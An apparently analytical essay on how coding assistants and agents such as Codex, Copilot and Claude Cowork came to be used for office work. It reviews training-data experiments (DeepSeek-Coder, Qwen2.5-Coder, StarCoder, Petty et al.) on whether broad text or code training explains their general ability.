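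The test at iter.ca shows the quality of the output best, because it prints long outputs in full. A programmer with direct access to Codex asked it to explain code, a programming task that requires prose. Codex explained the outline of a leap-year function correctly, but wrongly said that 2 goes into 50 two times with 10 left over. Given a short function from the Linux operating system, it recognised a red-black tree, a standard way of organising data, from the letters "rb" and the structure of the code. It then explained a second function, which it had made up, and ended by thanking viewers for watching the video. Codex's English was fluent, but a reader who didn't know the subject could not have told the correct parts from the invented ones.

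### What held such use back, and what remains

Several features of the early product got in the way of general use, though most of them existed to improve suggestions in code.

The programmer at iter.ca read the Copilot extension's source and found that it tried to parse the user's code into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, apparently to decide when to ask for a suggestion and when to stop. Text that isn't a program has no such tree. This reliance on parsing was probably why Copilot at first supported only a few languages, while Codex could write many more. The programmer also found that Copilot kept temperature, a setting for how often the model picks less probable tokens, between 0 and 0.8. Low values suit code, where the obvious solution is usually the best one, but they make prose more predictable.

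Length was also an obstacle, because someone who wanted an essay had to accept it a sentence or a paragraph at a time and redirect it along the way. Copilot's early chat feature could write at length, but it declined questions that had nothing to do with programming.

The most visible remaining restriction is the list of file types. In August 2026, Visual Studio Code's *AI settings reference* showed inline suggestions on by default for every language except plain text, Markdown and the box where programmers describe a change they are saving. So a user who follows Microsoft's advice to type in a Markdown file will get no inline suggestions until they change the setting. Microsoft's *Configure GitHub Copilot extensions for Visual Studio Code*, an exercise from another course, directs learners to the line that controls suggestions in Markdown.

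Copilot's list of excluded file types is a weak way to limit it to code. The list goes by file type, so it allows suggestions for English in a Python comment, or for a letter saved with a `.py` extension. It doesn't exclude LaTeX, although people write whole books in it. The setting also covers only inline suggestions, not chat. Visual Studio Code marks some settings, including the one that makes agents available, as ones an organisation can manage for its staff, but it doesn't mark the list of file types this way.

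The editor Zed also used to switch Copilot off by default for plain text and Markdown, apparently for reasons of quality. Its settings file included a comment that Copilot "can be a little strange on non-code files". Maki removed both the restriction and the comment in *Enable copilot in all file types by default*.

GitHub now encourages some of the uses that early users had to discover. Its *Not just for developers* recommends Copilot to product managers, security staff and people who run online communities. It suggests pasting in rough notes for Copilot to reformat, or selecting a whole document and asking for comments on typos, style and clarity. Users can add standing instructions, for example to have Copilot review a text with a particular audience in mind. Most of the examples still concern documents that belong to a software project, such as a README with a list of team members, but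 the same style check can be used on unrelated text, such as a wedding speech.

### Why a coding agent suits office work

Coding agents remove most of the limits on length and format. The user describes a task, and the agent program sends the description to the model with a list of tools. These typically let the model read a file, write a file, run a command or fetch a web page. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit, which in Visual Studio Code was 25 requests by default in August 2026.

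Developers designed this loop for software, but little in it is specific to that use. Reports, contracts and budgets are files too. The agent runs its commands through a program called the shell, which can start almost any other program installed on the computer, including tools that convert documents or do calculations on a table. Repetition suits research, where the result of one search determines the next and notes must be kept between steps.

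A coding agent can turn a folder of photographed receipts into a spreadsheet. It can list the files, read each image, enter the date and amount, and run a short calculation to check that the total agrees with the individual amounts. If a receipt is missing from the table, the agent can go back to it. An inline completion tool would only suggest text, so the user would have to do the other steps.

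Users can also equip an agent for office work without changing the model. Codex, the OpenAI agent that shares its name with the 2021 model, accepts "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for a recurring task. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics, reports that 26.6% of active Codex users used at least one skill in a week in June 2026, up from 5.4% at the beginning of March. Some skills come in packages for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Others contain an organisation's own rules, such as a team's writing standards.

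The safeguards around agents are mostly meant to prevent damage. Visual Studio Code's default settings require the user's approval before an agent deletes a file or downloads something with common commands. An administrator can restrict which websites an agent reaches, but that filter is off by default. Agents can also use the editor's built-in browser unless someone disables it. An agent could follow all of these settings while handling a request unrelated to code, such as planning a holiday.

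Office work has no tests that would make the agent revise a memo when its conclusion is wrong. Johnston and colleagues say OpenAI originally designed Codex for software partly because software work is easy to check.

### What the makers report

According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the company expected developers to use its coding agent, Claude Code, for coding, and they did, but they soon used it for "almost everything else". VentureBeat, a technology news site, quotes the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny, who listed holiday research, slide decks and sorting out email among the uses.

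In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for people who don't program, built on the same foundations as Claude Code. The user gives it access to a folder, where it can read, edit and create files. Anthropic's examples included turning screenshots of expenses into a spreadsheet and drafting a report from scattered notes. Anthropic's tutorial also covers sorting a downloads folder and finding duplicate photographs.

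Within a year, Cowork's design, which began as a tool for programmers, had become part of Anthropic's general chatbot. Cowork reached the web and mobile phones in July (Hale, 2026, *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*). In September Anthropic merged it with ordinary chat for individual subscribers, under the heading *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, and in October it extended the merger to large organisations (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*).

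CFi.CN's *Anthropic推Claude Cowork AI 用户多用于业务辅助任务* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives figures that Anthropic also published on what people do with Cowork, based on 1.2 million anonymised sessions. Business processes and operations made up 33.4%, for example combining scattered information into a report or preparing a checklist for new staff. Slides, documents and proposals made up another 16.4%. Anthropic sells Cowork for office work, and the figures show that the machinery of a coding agent is useful there. They don't measure how often programmers use Claude Code itself for tasks other than coding.

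OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users in early June, six times as many as in February. About 20% were knowledge workers, meaning people who do office work other than programming, and this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers. They used Codex mainly to produce reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts.

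Johnston and colleagues give more detail. They used a language model to label each request as software development, other work or personal business, and gave each user the label that appeared most often in the previous 30 days. As a check, they compared the labels of some OpenAI employees with their job titles, and more than 90% of both engineers and sales staff landed in the expected group. Adding up the study's finer categories gives roughly this division of users in June 2026:

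| What users mostly asked for | Individual accounts | Organisational accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | 59% | 68% |
| Other work | 30% | 26% |
| Personal matters | 8% | 4% |

The columns add up to less than 100% because the study leaves out very small groups. On individual accounts, the largest group outside software was in education, at 7% of users. The personal uses included hobbies, household finances and entertainment.

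These shares for other work are higher than the 20% in OpenAI's announcement, so a reasonable estimate is that between a fifth and a third of users used Codex mainly for work other than programming. The method also misses some of what users did, because a developer who asks for a travel plan once a week still counts as a developer, and an accountant who mostly asks for scripts may count as a developer too.

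Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, reports a 137-fold increase in Codex use by non-developers and points out that all the figures come from OpenAI. The study's growth charts begin in August 2025, a few months after Codex's limited first release, so the increase probably started from a small number of such users.

Most people still took general questions to other tools. Fewer than 1% of individuals who used either ChatGPT or Codex in a four-week period used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users in organisations. Use among non-technical staff was also uneven. Codex produced 17.6% of all the text that legal staff in outside organisations generated with the two products, but only 1.9% for the average member of that group, which means that a few heavy users generated most of the Codex text.

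Inside OpenAI, by contrast, Codex had become the main AI tool in the legal, finance and recruiting departments by about April 2026, according to the company. Legal and recruiting had hardly used it in January. These employees had training sessions, unlimited use and coworkers who built the product, and Johnston and colleagues warn that they are not typical. Still, lawyers and recruiters switched from a chatbot to a coding agent, which suggests that the product's label as a coding tool was not much of an obstacle once the other barriers were gone.

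### Code for another purpose, and text written directly

The usage figures combine tasks that the assistant does by writing a program with tasks that involve no program, a difference that matters to anyone who wants to limit a code assistant to code. GitHub's guide for non-developers has an example of each. In one, a project manager has a table of tasks and wants a separate file for each person. Copilot writes a Python script to split the table and explains to someone who has never programmed how to run it. In the other, the user pastes in rough notes and Copilot organizes them without writing a program.

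Splitting the table requires programming ability, so even a model that knew little besides code might do it well. Because the request mentions Python and the output is Python, a rule that allowed only programming would have to allow it. Whether it counts as general-purpose use depends on whether we judge it by its method or its purpose. Reformatting the notes, by contrast, requires a command of English, which is the ability that needs explaining in a model built for code.

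The Codex study can't separate non-coding requests that Codex handled by writing code from those it handled without code, because Johnston and colleagues sorted tasks by the result the user asked for and disregarded the tools Codex used. If someone asks for an analysis of sales figures and Codex writes a program to produce it, the request counts as data analysis. The figures on tool use help only a little. About 60% of exchanges with Codex involved at least one external tool, compared with 22% for ChatGPT, but the remaining 40% must include many plain questions about code.

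Larger tasks often mix code and prose. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a researcher named Hall who had an agent update an old academic paper. With little prompting, the agent gathered new data, ran the analyses, produced figures and tables, and drafted a new paper. Most of that work calls for programs, but the agent also had to write prose for the draft.

Hall then paid a graduate student to check everything by hand. Much of the work was correct, but the agent had failed to collect some of the data it needed and had miscategorized some of the rest. These mistakes would not necessarily have stopped a program from running, and a well-written draft would not have revealed them. Hall concluded that the agent needed close supervision from someone with a doctoral student's training.

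## Whether the general ability comes from broad internet text

The explanation that traces general-purpose use to broad internet text is a short argument with three premises:

1. Code models start from a model trained on broad text, or their developers mix broad text into the code.
2. That text gives them most of their knowledge of the world and their fluency in ordinary language.
3. Training on code leaves much of this in place.

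If all three premises are true, it is unsurprising that people use code assistants for general purposes. But any one of them could be false while the other two are true. For example, a code model might start from a general model and gain nothing from it, or gain a great deal and later lose it.

Testing the premises requires models whose developers published both the training data and some scores outside programming. Most of these models date from 2021 to 2024 and are weak by today's standards. In 2024, one of the strongest, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, fixed 12.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, reports a best score of 97% on a checked subset of that test by September 2026. The old models are still useful for measuring how much models differ when their training data differ, but the size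 of the difference may not carry over to much larger models.

### Where code models get broad text

Codex got its general ability from GPT-3, which was trained on broad internet text. People on an online forum argued about whether Codex had trained on internet text at all, because of one passage in the paper. Chen and colleagues had expected GPT-3's command of English to help, since programmers give Codex its tasks in English. They were surprised to find that models that started from GPT-3 ended up no better at code than models trained on code from scratch. Starting from GPT-3 did make training faster, so OpenAI did it in all the later experiments and used the models trained from scratch only for comparison. The paper gives this reason in the sentence right after the surprising result, which can suggest, if read alone, that Codex itself started from scratch.

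Developers since then have usually added broad text on purpose. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Alibaba removed all the code from general text in Qwen2.5's training data, then added that text to the code model's training mixture to preserve its general abilities. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar approach by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, which trained a partly trained copy of its general model DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion more tokens. About 30% of these were natural language from DeepSeek-V2's own data.

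Most code models from 2025 and 2026 whose origins are public follow the same pattern. *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes Mify-Coder, which the Indian company Infosys made by training a model of business text on a mix of 78% code, 12% text and 10% mathematics. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for coding agents that Alibaba built on the general model Qwen3-Next. Alibaba trained it on trillions more tokens, mostly from GitHub and the web, and kept machine-generated coding tasks to a minimum because too many can over-specialise a model. Mellum 2 did not start from a general model, but more than half of its pretraining data was web and general text.

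A few developers left out the general web, so their models are the most useful for testing whether general ability comes from it. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes StarCoderBase, which was trained entirely on material from GitHub. The training data in *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was 87% code, 10% English from GitHub's Markdown files and the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and 3% Chinese articles unrelated to code. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a model that ByteDance trained on 6 trillion tokens of code, records of code changes, and web pages related to code.

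None of the three left out English. ByteDance trained a simple classifier to find "code-related" pages, but in testing only 45% of the pages it picked were about code. A second filter scored the pages for quality. At first it scored shopping sites too highly because their pages are neatly laid out, so ByteDance had to correct it. For files from GitHub, the quality filter gave higher scores to those with a reasonable number of comments, which would tend to keep English in the data.

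### What equal coding scores can hide

The Codex result can look like evidence against the second premise. If starting from GPT-3 made no difference in the end, there seems little reason to credit GPT-3's training for any of Codex's abilities.

But Chen and colleagues were comparing coding ability, and they had so much code that starting from GPT-3 hardly mattered. Suppose that starting from GPT-3 helped as much as 5 billion extra tokens of Python (an invented figure). This would double the effective amount of data for a model trained on 5 billion tokens, but add only 5% for Codex, which trained on 100 billion. The effect of 5% more data would be hard to detect in a test of 164 problems. Chen and colleagues suggested that the size of the dataset might explain the result.

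More Python lets a model trained from scratch catch up in Python, but not in its knowledge of other subjects, such as the French Revolution. Two models could therefore have the same HumanEval score but know very different amounts of history, and the Codex experiment would not have detected the difference. The experiment does show that the English in code files was enough to teach a model to follow short English descriptions of functions, since HumanEval problems are written that way.

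DeepSeek later came close to running the missing comparison. After training a 6.7-billion-parameter model from scratch, Guo and colleagues made a second version, v1.5, by training the general model DeepSeek-LLM 7B on 2 trillion tokens, most of them code. (The conclusion of their paper gives 2 billion, evidently a slip.) They ran both models through the same tests before any fine-tuning:

| Test | What it asks for | Trained from scratch | Built on a general model |
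|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 60.6% | 60.4% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics, solved by writing programs | 19.2% | 24.7% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 36.6% | 49.1% |
| HellaSwag | The sensible ending to an everyday description | 53.8% | 69.9% |
| WinoGrande | Which of two things a sentence refers to | 57.1% | 63.8% |

The two models are level on Python but differ widely on everything else. On MMLU, the model trained from scratch scored 11.6 points above guessing, while v1.5 scored 24.1 points above, about twice the margin. Someone who saw only the Python results would conclude that starting from a general model made no difference, which is what the Codex team found.

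The two models differ in several other ways, so the comparison is imperfect. The second had more training in total, since its 2 trillion tokens came on top of DeepSeek-LLM's earlier training. Its new data also contained more natural language (30%, compared with 13% for the first model), though much of this was about code or mathematics. DeepSeek turned half of the first model's files into fill-in-the-middle exercises, but used only ordinary next-token prediction for the second. This could matter a little, because Guo and colleagues found in a side experiment that a model trained entirely on such exercises was best at filling gaps and worst at ordinary completion. The first model also trained on longer stretches of text, which should make no difference to short questions.

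The extra prose only makes it harder to tell when the broad text helped. Whether v1.5 gained from its general starting point or from the richer mixture afterwards, it gained from text other than code. The more serious problem is that v1.5 also had more training in total. A fair test would have trained the first model on the same number of extra tokens, all of them code and programming text, but DeepSeek doesn't report doing this. It is hard to see how more code could have added 12 points on a test that covers law, history and medicine, but some of the gain might have come from longer training.

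Guo and colleagues concluded that the most effective code models are those built on strong general models, because a coding assistant has to understand what people ask for. In their own tests, though, the model trained from scratch still scored slightly higher after fine-tuning than the one built on a general model, on both HumanEval (66.1% to 64.1%) and MBPP (65.4% to 64.6%). Both benchmarks use short problems with clear instructions, so the benefit might appear only when a programmer's request is long or vague.

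### Adding text to the mixture

Hui and colleagues varied the mixture directly. Before training Qwen2.5-Coder, they tried three mixtures of code, text and mathematics on the 7-billion-parameter version:

| Code : text : mathematics | Common coding tests | BigCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | C-Eval | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 : 0 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 23.8 | 42.8 | 35.9 | 58.3 |
| 85 : 10 : 5 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 70.0 |
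| 70 : 20 : 10 | 48.3 | 38.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 73.5 |

BigCodeBench is another programming test, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and C-Eval is a set of Chinese examination questions. (The paper's table prints 15% text for the middle mixture, which would add up to 105%. The accompanying text implies 10%.)

The mixture with the most text did best overall, and Alibaba chose it. The model trained on this mixture, which was one fifth text and one tenth mathematics, scored 20 points higher on MMLU than the model trained on code alone. Some of that gain must be due to the mathematics, since MMLU includes mathematical subjects. The 28-point gain on Chinese examinations is harder to attribute to mathematics.

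Hui and colleagues also write that this mixture outperformed those with more code, possibly because text and mathematics help with programming once there is enough of them. The coding columns don't support this, since pure code beat the chosen mixture by 1.5 points in one and 2 points in the other. The threshold idea might explain why the middle mixture did worst on code, but each mixture was run only once, so this could also be chance. The paper also gives the pure-code run's average as 31.3, but the seven scores in that row average 37.3. With that corrected, the chosen mixture still has the higher average, by about 18 points instead of 24.

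A more important uncertainty is which weights these three runs started from. Hui and colleagues say they made the finished models by continuing to pretrain Qwen2.5, but they don't say whether the mixture experiment started there too. If the runs started from scratch, they show how much general knowledge a model gains from each mixture, which bears on the second premise. If they started from Qwen2.5, they show how much of its general knowledge the model keeps, which bears on the third. A general Qwen2.5 model of this size scores about 72% on MMLU, so in that case the pure-code run would have lost about 29 points and the chosen mixture about 9. Either way, the text in the mixture made a large difference to the score.

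The "pure code" data probably also included programming tutorials, documentation and blogs. Alibaba collected these from the web, and they don't clearly fit either of the other two categories in the three-way split. Training on ordinary web pages may therefore account for part of the 42.8% score on MMLU from "code alone".

Developers can add general text to the training data with little loss in programming ability. Infosys found the same when it tested mixtures for Mify-Coder. The model solved 18.3% of HumanEval with nearly 93% code, 17.7% with 78% code, and 17.1% with about 76%, a difference of one problem at each step.

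### What repositories can teach on their own

StarCoderBase had no general web text in its training data, so its scores show how well a model can do when trained only on what programmers write for each other. That material still included a lot of English. Markdown files made up about 10% of the training tokens, discussions of bugs and proposed changes 7%, web page files 4%, and notebooks, which mix explanation with code, 2%. Li and colleagues estimated that natural language made up roughly 20% of the 1 trillion training tokens. That is about 200 billion tokens, twice the number used in all of Codex's training on Python.

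The team also cleaned the discussions, which made them better examples of human conversation. They removed comments by bots, text that email programs had inserted, very short threads, and non-English threads. They mostly kept threads with at least two participants and replaced usernames with numbers.

Li and colleagues then tested the model on MMLU and on CoQA, in which the model answers a series of questions about a passage. CoQA scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the model's answers match the reference answers.

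| Model | Type | Parameters (billions) | MMLU | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | General | 13 | 46.9% | 0.73 |
| LLaMA-7B | General | 7 | 35.1% | 0.71 |
| StarCoderBase | Code | 15.5 | 34.2% | 0.67 |
| GPT-NeoX | General | 20 | 32.9% | 0.73 |
| CodeGen-Multi | Code | 16 | 27.8% | 0.59 |

StarCoderBase scored well below LLaMA-13B, Meta's general model of about the same size, on tests of knowledge. The gap was much smaller in reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the facts. We would expect this pattern if training on repositories teaches a model to handle English but gives it little knowledge of most subjects.

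GPT-NeoX, a larger model trained on a broad collection of text, scored slightly lower than StarCoderBase on MMLU. Training on broad text therefore does not guarantee broad knowledge, at least in a form MMLU can measure. But in 2023 many models scored so close to chance on hard tests that a difference of a point or two meant little. On questions from the American law school admission test, for example, StarCoderBase scored 19%, no better than guessing among five answers, and OPT, a general model with 175 billion parameters, scored only 22%.

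StereoSet, a test of social bias, also gives a better measure of basic fluency. It presents sentences with a missing word and several possible completions, some sensible and one unrelated. The sentences cover subjects that have nothing to do with software, such as gender, religion and people's jobs. StarCoderBase ranked a sensible completion above the unrelated one 86.2% of the time, compared with 87.6% for LLaMA-13B. By this measure, the English in repositories was enough to make StarCoderBase nearly as fluent as LLaMA-13B.

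The model was weaker at writing a page of sensible argument, which is much harder than choosing a sensible word. Li and colleagues tested StarCoderBase on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 8.4% of them when it had to write out its reasoning in English, and 21.5% when it could write the steps as a Python program for a computer to run. LLaMA-13B did about equally well either way (17.8% in English and 16.9% in Python). So a model trained on repositories could solve more everyday problems than its English alone would suggest, provided it could turn them into code.

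The same study, by Li and colleagues, contains some of the few available scores for an early Codex model on tasks in ordinary English. The model is code-cushman-001, a 12-billion-parameter OpenAI model that Guo and colleagues identify as the first one behind Copilot. It scored 48.1% on questions about very short stories, compared with 50.4% for StarCoderBase, and 16.4% on reasoning puzzles in plain English, compared with 21.0%. If code-cushman-001 started from GPT-3, as the Codex models in the research paper did, its earlier training on general text gave it no visible advantage over a model trained only on GitHub data. However, StarCoderBase was trained on far more code and GitHub text, and neither test depends much on factual knowledge, which is where GPT-3's training should have helped most.

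### Whether conversation training explains it instead

A sceptic could accept all these results and still credit the general ability of a finished assistant to its fine-tuning on questions and answers.

Guo and colleagues tested both DeepSeek models again after fine-tuning them on about 2 billion tokens of instructions. The MMLU score of the model trained from scratch rose from 36.6% to 37.2%, and that of v1.5 rose from 49.1% to 49.5%. Their HellaSwag scores rose by 1.2 and 2.3 points. The gap between the two models stayed about the same, so the fine-tuning had not supplied the knowledge that the model trained from scratch lacked.

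Alibaba's fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Coder is unlikely to have supplied the general ability either. Hui and colleagues found that too many examples without code made the model worse at programming, so they removed most of them. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* similarly states that the model acquires much of its knowledge in the earlier stages of training, and that fine-tuning teaches it to use that knowledge to follow instructions.

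That habit matters to users, however, and multiple-choice tests measure it badly. Zhu and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V2's slightly higher scores on tests of open conversation to general-purpose fine-tuning. On MT-bench, for example, it scored 8.97 out of 10, while the code model scored 8.77. Conversation training therefore helps explain why finished assistants give general answers so easily, but the content of those answers comes mostly from pretraining.

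### How much survives training on code

The third premise is that code training leaves the general ability largely intact. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 is the best large test of it, because Zhu and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek-V2 on many general tasks. The two are siblings more than parent and child. Both came from the same model after 4.2 trillion tokens of training. DeepSeek-V2 then continued on general data to 8.1 trillion, while the code model continued on a mixture of 60% code, 30% natural language and 10% mathematics to 10.2 trillion. DeepSeek also made a smaller pair in the same way. These are the scores of the finished chat versions:

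| Test | General, 236 billion parameters | Code, 236 billion | General, 16 billion | Code, 16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge, multiple choice) | 78.1 | 79.2 | 55.7 | 60.1 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 79.7 | 83.9 | 48.1 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 41.6 | 65.0 | 11.4 | 38.1 |
| TriviaQA (facts, no options given) | 86.7 | 82.3 | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| NaturalQuestions (facts, no options given) | 53.4 | 47.5 | 35.5 | 30.8 |

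Code training seems not to have lowered scores on MMLU, which provides answer options, but both code models were worse at producing facts without options. The larger one lost about a ninth of its score on NaturalQuestions. That test resembles ordinary use of a code assistant, since users who ask factual questions don't supply options. The gains on BBH and Arena-Hard don't purely measure general ability either, since Arena-Hard contains many questions about code and mathematics.

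Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller code model's losses on facts mainly to its having less web data in pretraining. That explanation fits the large pair of models, but their own figures make it doubtful for the small pair. After the two small models separated, the general one trained on another 1.5 trillion tokens of all kinds, while the code model trained on 6 trillion, including 1.8 trillion (30%) of natural language. The code model therefore had at least as much general text as the general model but still recalled fewer facts. Its 4.2 trillion tokens of code and mathematics may have interfered with what it had learned, although differences in fine-tuning could also have contributed.

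Training on a smaller amount of additional code has less effect on general ability. StarCoder is StarCoderBase trained on another 35 billion tokens of Python, and the extra training barely changed its results outside code. Its MMLU score went from 34.2% to 33.9%, and its CoQA score stayed at 0.67. In the earlier comparison, Qwen2.5-Coder also showed modest losses relative to Qwen2.5, partly offset by gains.

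The later training of all these models included some natural language, except possibly for StarCoder, whose extra training was short. They show that general ability survives when developers take steps to preserve it, but not what happens after a very long run of code with no other text, as in the training of Codex. If the pure-code run at Alibaba started from Qwen2.5, it would show that such training causes a heavy loss of general ability.

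### General scores of newer code models

Recent models give less evidence of this kind, because their makers mostly advertise programming scores. The table of releases from January 2025 to October 2026 in *Beyond Passing Tests* lists each model's architecture, training cutoff and vendor-reported coding results. Infosys compared Mify-Coder with other models on writing code and calling software functions. ByteDance also tested Seed-Coder only on coding, and acknowledges that its general language understanding is limited. Seed-Coder was trained on 6 trillion tokens, six times as many as StarCoderBase, so more code and programming pages evidently did not make up for the absence of the general web.

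Mellum 2, by contrast, scored close to a general model on MMLU and higher than the general models in the comparison on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. Kojic and colleagues report an MMLU-Pro score of 59.3%, against 48.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 52.4% for the newer Qwen3.5-4B. Mellum 2 uses only 2.5 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than either Qwen model. Question-and-answer data in the later phases of its pretraining may have helped.

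### How much of the argument holds

The first premise is true of most code models now in use, though the makers of the leading commercial models don't publish their data. The third premise is true if developers keep general text in the mixture. The knowledge then largely survives, though factual recall still suffers somewhat.

The second premise combines two claims. One of them, that broad text greatly raises general ability, has strong evidence behind it. DeepSeek's two models and Alibaba's three mixtures have different flaws as experiments, but in both cases knowledge rose by 12 to 20 points on MMLU while programming ability hardly changed. If the text were not responsible, each result would need a separate coincidence to explain it.

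A code model can have some general ability without training on broad text. StarCoderBase could answer questions about a passage nearly as well as a general model, and could tell a sensible English sentence from a senseless one. In many tasks people give a code assistant, such as shortening a paragraph or organizing rough notes, the user supplies the facts and the model needs only to know English. A model trained on repositories might do these tasks passably, but it would be more likely to write something fluent and wrong if asked about the causes of a war.

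Leaving out web text to confine a model to programming would therefore remove much of its knowledge but leave much of its English. None of these teams also removed the English from the repositories, from which a model learns what programmers mean by their requests. Nor did any of them run the comparison needed to measure the contribution of broad text reliably, which is to train two otherwise identical models for the same number of tokens, one with broad text and one with the same amount of programmers' prose in its place.

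## What training on code itself does to non-code text

Code models get most of their knowledge of the world from general text, but training on code might also improve their general ability. Programs contain nested structures and names that keep their meaning for hundreds of lines, so a model that learns to predict code might also get better at following an argument or instructions in English.

### A code model that was good at reasoning

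Much of the early interest in this idea came from code-davinci-002, a code model OpenAI offered in 2022. Researchers often used it for reasoning tests in plain English, such as arithmetic word problems. OpenAI's documentation listed it as the base for text-davinci-002, a general assistant, and described text-davinci-003 as an improvement on that assistant. So OpenAI's main general models that year were derived from a code model.

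In 2022, Fu and Khot suggested that code was at least partly responsible for the improvement between the "001" and "002" generations of these models, especially in step-by-step reasoning (recounted in Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024, *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*). This was a reasonable guess, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it, because the company did not publish the training data for either generation. The newer models might also have had more text, cleaner text or longer training, any of which could have raised their scores.

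Comparing code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of training on code either. text-davinci-003 was built from code-davinci-002, so both share the same training on code, and a difference between their scores mostly reflects what OpenAI did afterwards.

Open models have a milder form of the same problem. Code Llama, for example, has had more training in total than Llama 2, as well as more training on code. Comparing the two models also covers only two amounts of code, so it can't show whether a little code helps and a lot hurts. Petty and colleagues found a similar imbalance in total training in an earlier experiment, which compared a model trained on about 42 billion tokens of text and code with one trained on about 26.5 billion tokens of text alone.

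### Varying the share of code

To separate these causes, Petty and colleagues trained models with about 374 million parameters from scratch. Throughout training, they mixed text from a cleaned collection of English web pages with code from public GitHub repositories. For each mixture, they trained five models from different random starting points.

They varied the share of code in two ways. In one set of runs the total stayed at 132 billion tokens while code rose from 0% to 90% of it, so every token of code displaced a token of text. In the other, the text stayed at 132 billion tokens and the team added code on top, up to an equal amount. If m is the share of code, the total in this second set is

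N_total = N_text / (1 − m)

which comes to 264 billion tokens at 50% code. Those models had more training overall, so the team also trained text-only models on matching totals.

For each test, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of code. A slope of 0.1 means the line rises by 10 percentage points between no code and all code. No model was trained on code alone, so these figures are extrapolations, especially in the second set.

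| Test | Slope, total data fixed | Slope, text fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Turning sentences into formal notation (COGS-vf, harder cases) | 0.147 | 0.165 |
| Arithmetic with five-digit numbers | 0.121 | 0.397 |
| Turning active sentences into passive ones | −0.416 | −0.263 |
| Finding the meaning that several words share | −0.093 | −0.049 |
| General knowledge | −0.084 | −0.097 |
| Reasoning about fantasy situations | −0.047 | −0.062 |
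| Working out what an indirect answer implies | −0.013 | 0.006 |

### Where code helped

In COGS-vf, a model must turn a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a formula that names the action, the eater and the thing eaten. The harder cases put a familiar structure in a new position. For example, a model trained only on sentences in which a phrase like "on the bed" describes the object might be tested on one in which it describes the subject.

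The text-only controls show that this gain was due to the code. At the 50% mixture, the fitted accuracy was about 24% for models with added code and about 15% for models with the same amount of extra text. Extra text didn't help on this test. In the easier cases the models already scored above 90%, so there was little room for code to improve them.

A more mundane explanation for such a gain is that code teaches a model syntax, such as closing brackets. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a study of tool use in small models, argues this way about tool calls, an agent's structured requests to use a tool. Braces, colons and short quoted names are very common in code and rare in web prose. A model trained on 65% code therefore gives them a high probability from the start, while a model trained mostly on prose has to overcome a low probability at each of these tokens.

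Petty and colleagues tested this explanation on their own results by counting how often the formulas had balanced parentheses. More code in training barely changed this rate and sometimes lowered it slightly. The improvement therefore came from putting the right words in the right roles. This is compatible with the argument about tool calls, which concerns what a model tends to write without practice, because these models had practised the notation during fine-tuning.

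Arithmetic also improved, especially for longer numbers. When the total amount of training data was fixed, accuracy peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall. When the amount of text was fixed and code was added, accuracy rose about three times as steeply. The published slopes for arithmetic include no text-only control, so some of the steeper rise may come from longer training.

### Where code hurt, and how far to trust it

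The largest loss was in turning active sentences into passive ones, a task whose input and output are both English. The text-only controls also got worse at this with longer training, so code cannot be the only cause of the decline, but it still made a large difference. At the 50% mixture, the fitted lines give about 64% for the models trained with code and 82% for the controls.

As the share of code rose, general knowledge scores fell just as steeply when the amount of text stayed the same as when code displaced text. Having less text to learn facts from could explain the loss only in the second case, so there seems to be some interference between code and prose. Petty and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that a smaller relative share of language weakens the habits a model needs for linguistic tasks.

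The last two rows of the table are much weaker evidence. Petty and colleagues list both tests among those that code harms, but the slopes for indirect answers are close to zero and have opposite signs. These are also yes-or-no questions, and the line for a model with no code starts at 52% or less, which is so close to guessing that the model has little ability to lose. The fantasy questions have the same weakness, with a starting point of about 55%.

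### The average effect of code

The researchers picked these tests because code made a visible difference. To measure code's effect more generally, Petty and colleagues used the non-programming tasks in BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks. They calculated a slope for each task, then shuffled the code shares within each task and fitted the lines again. This let them test whether the whole set of original slopes could have arisen by chance.

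In the main reported case, multiple-choice questions with the total fixed, the real slopes varied more than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002) and had a higher upper quartile (p = 0.006). The difference in the average slope was not significant.

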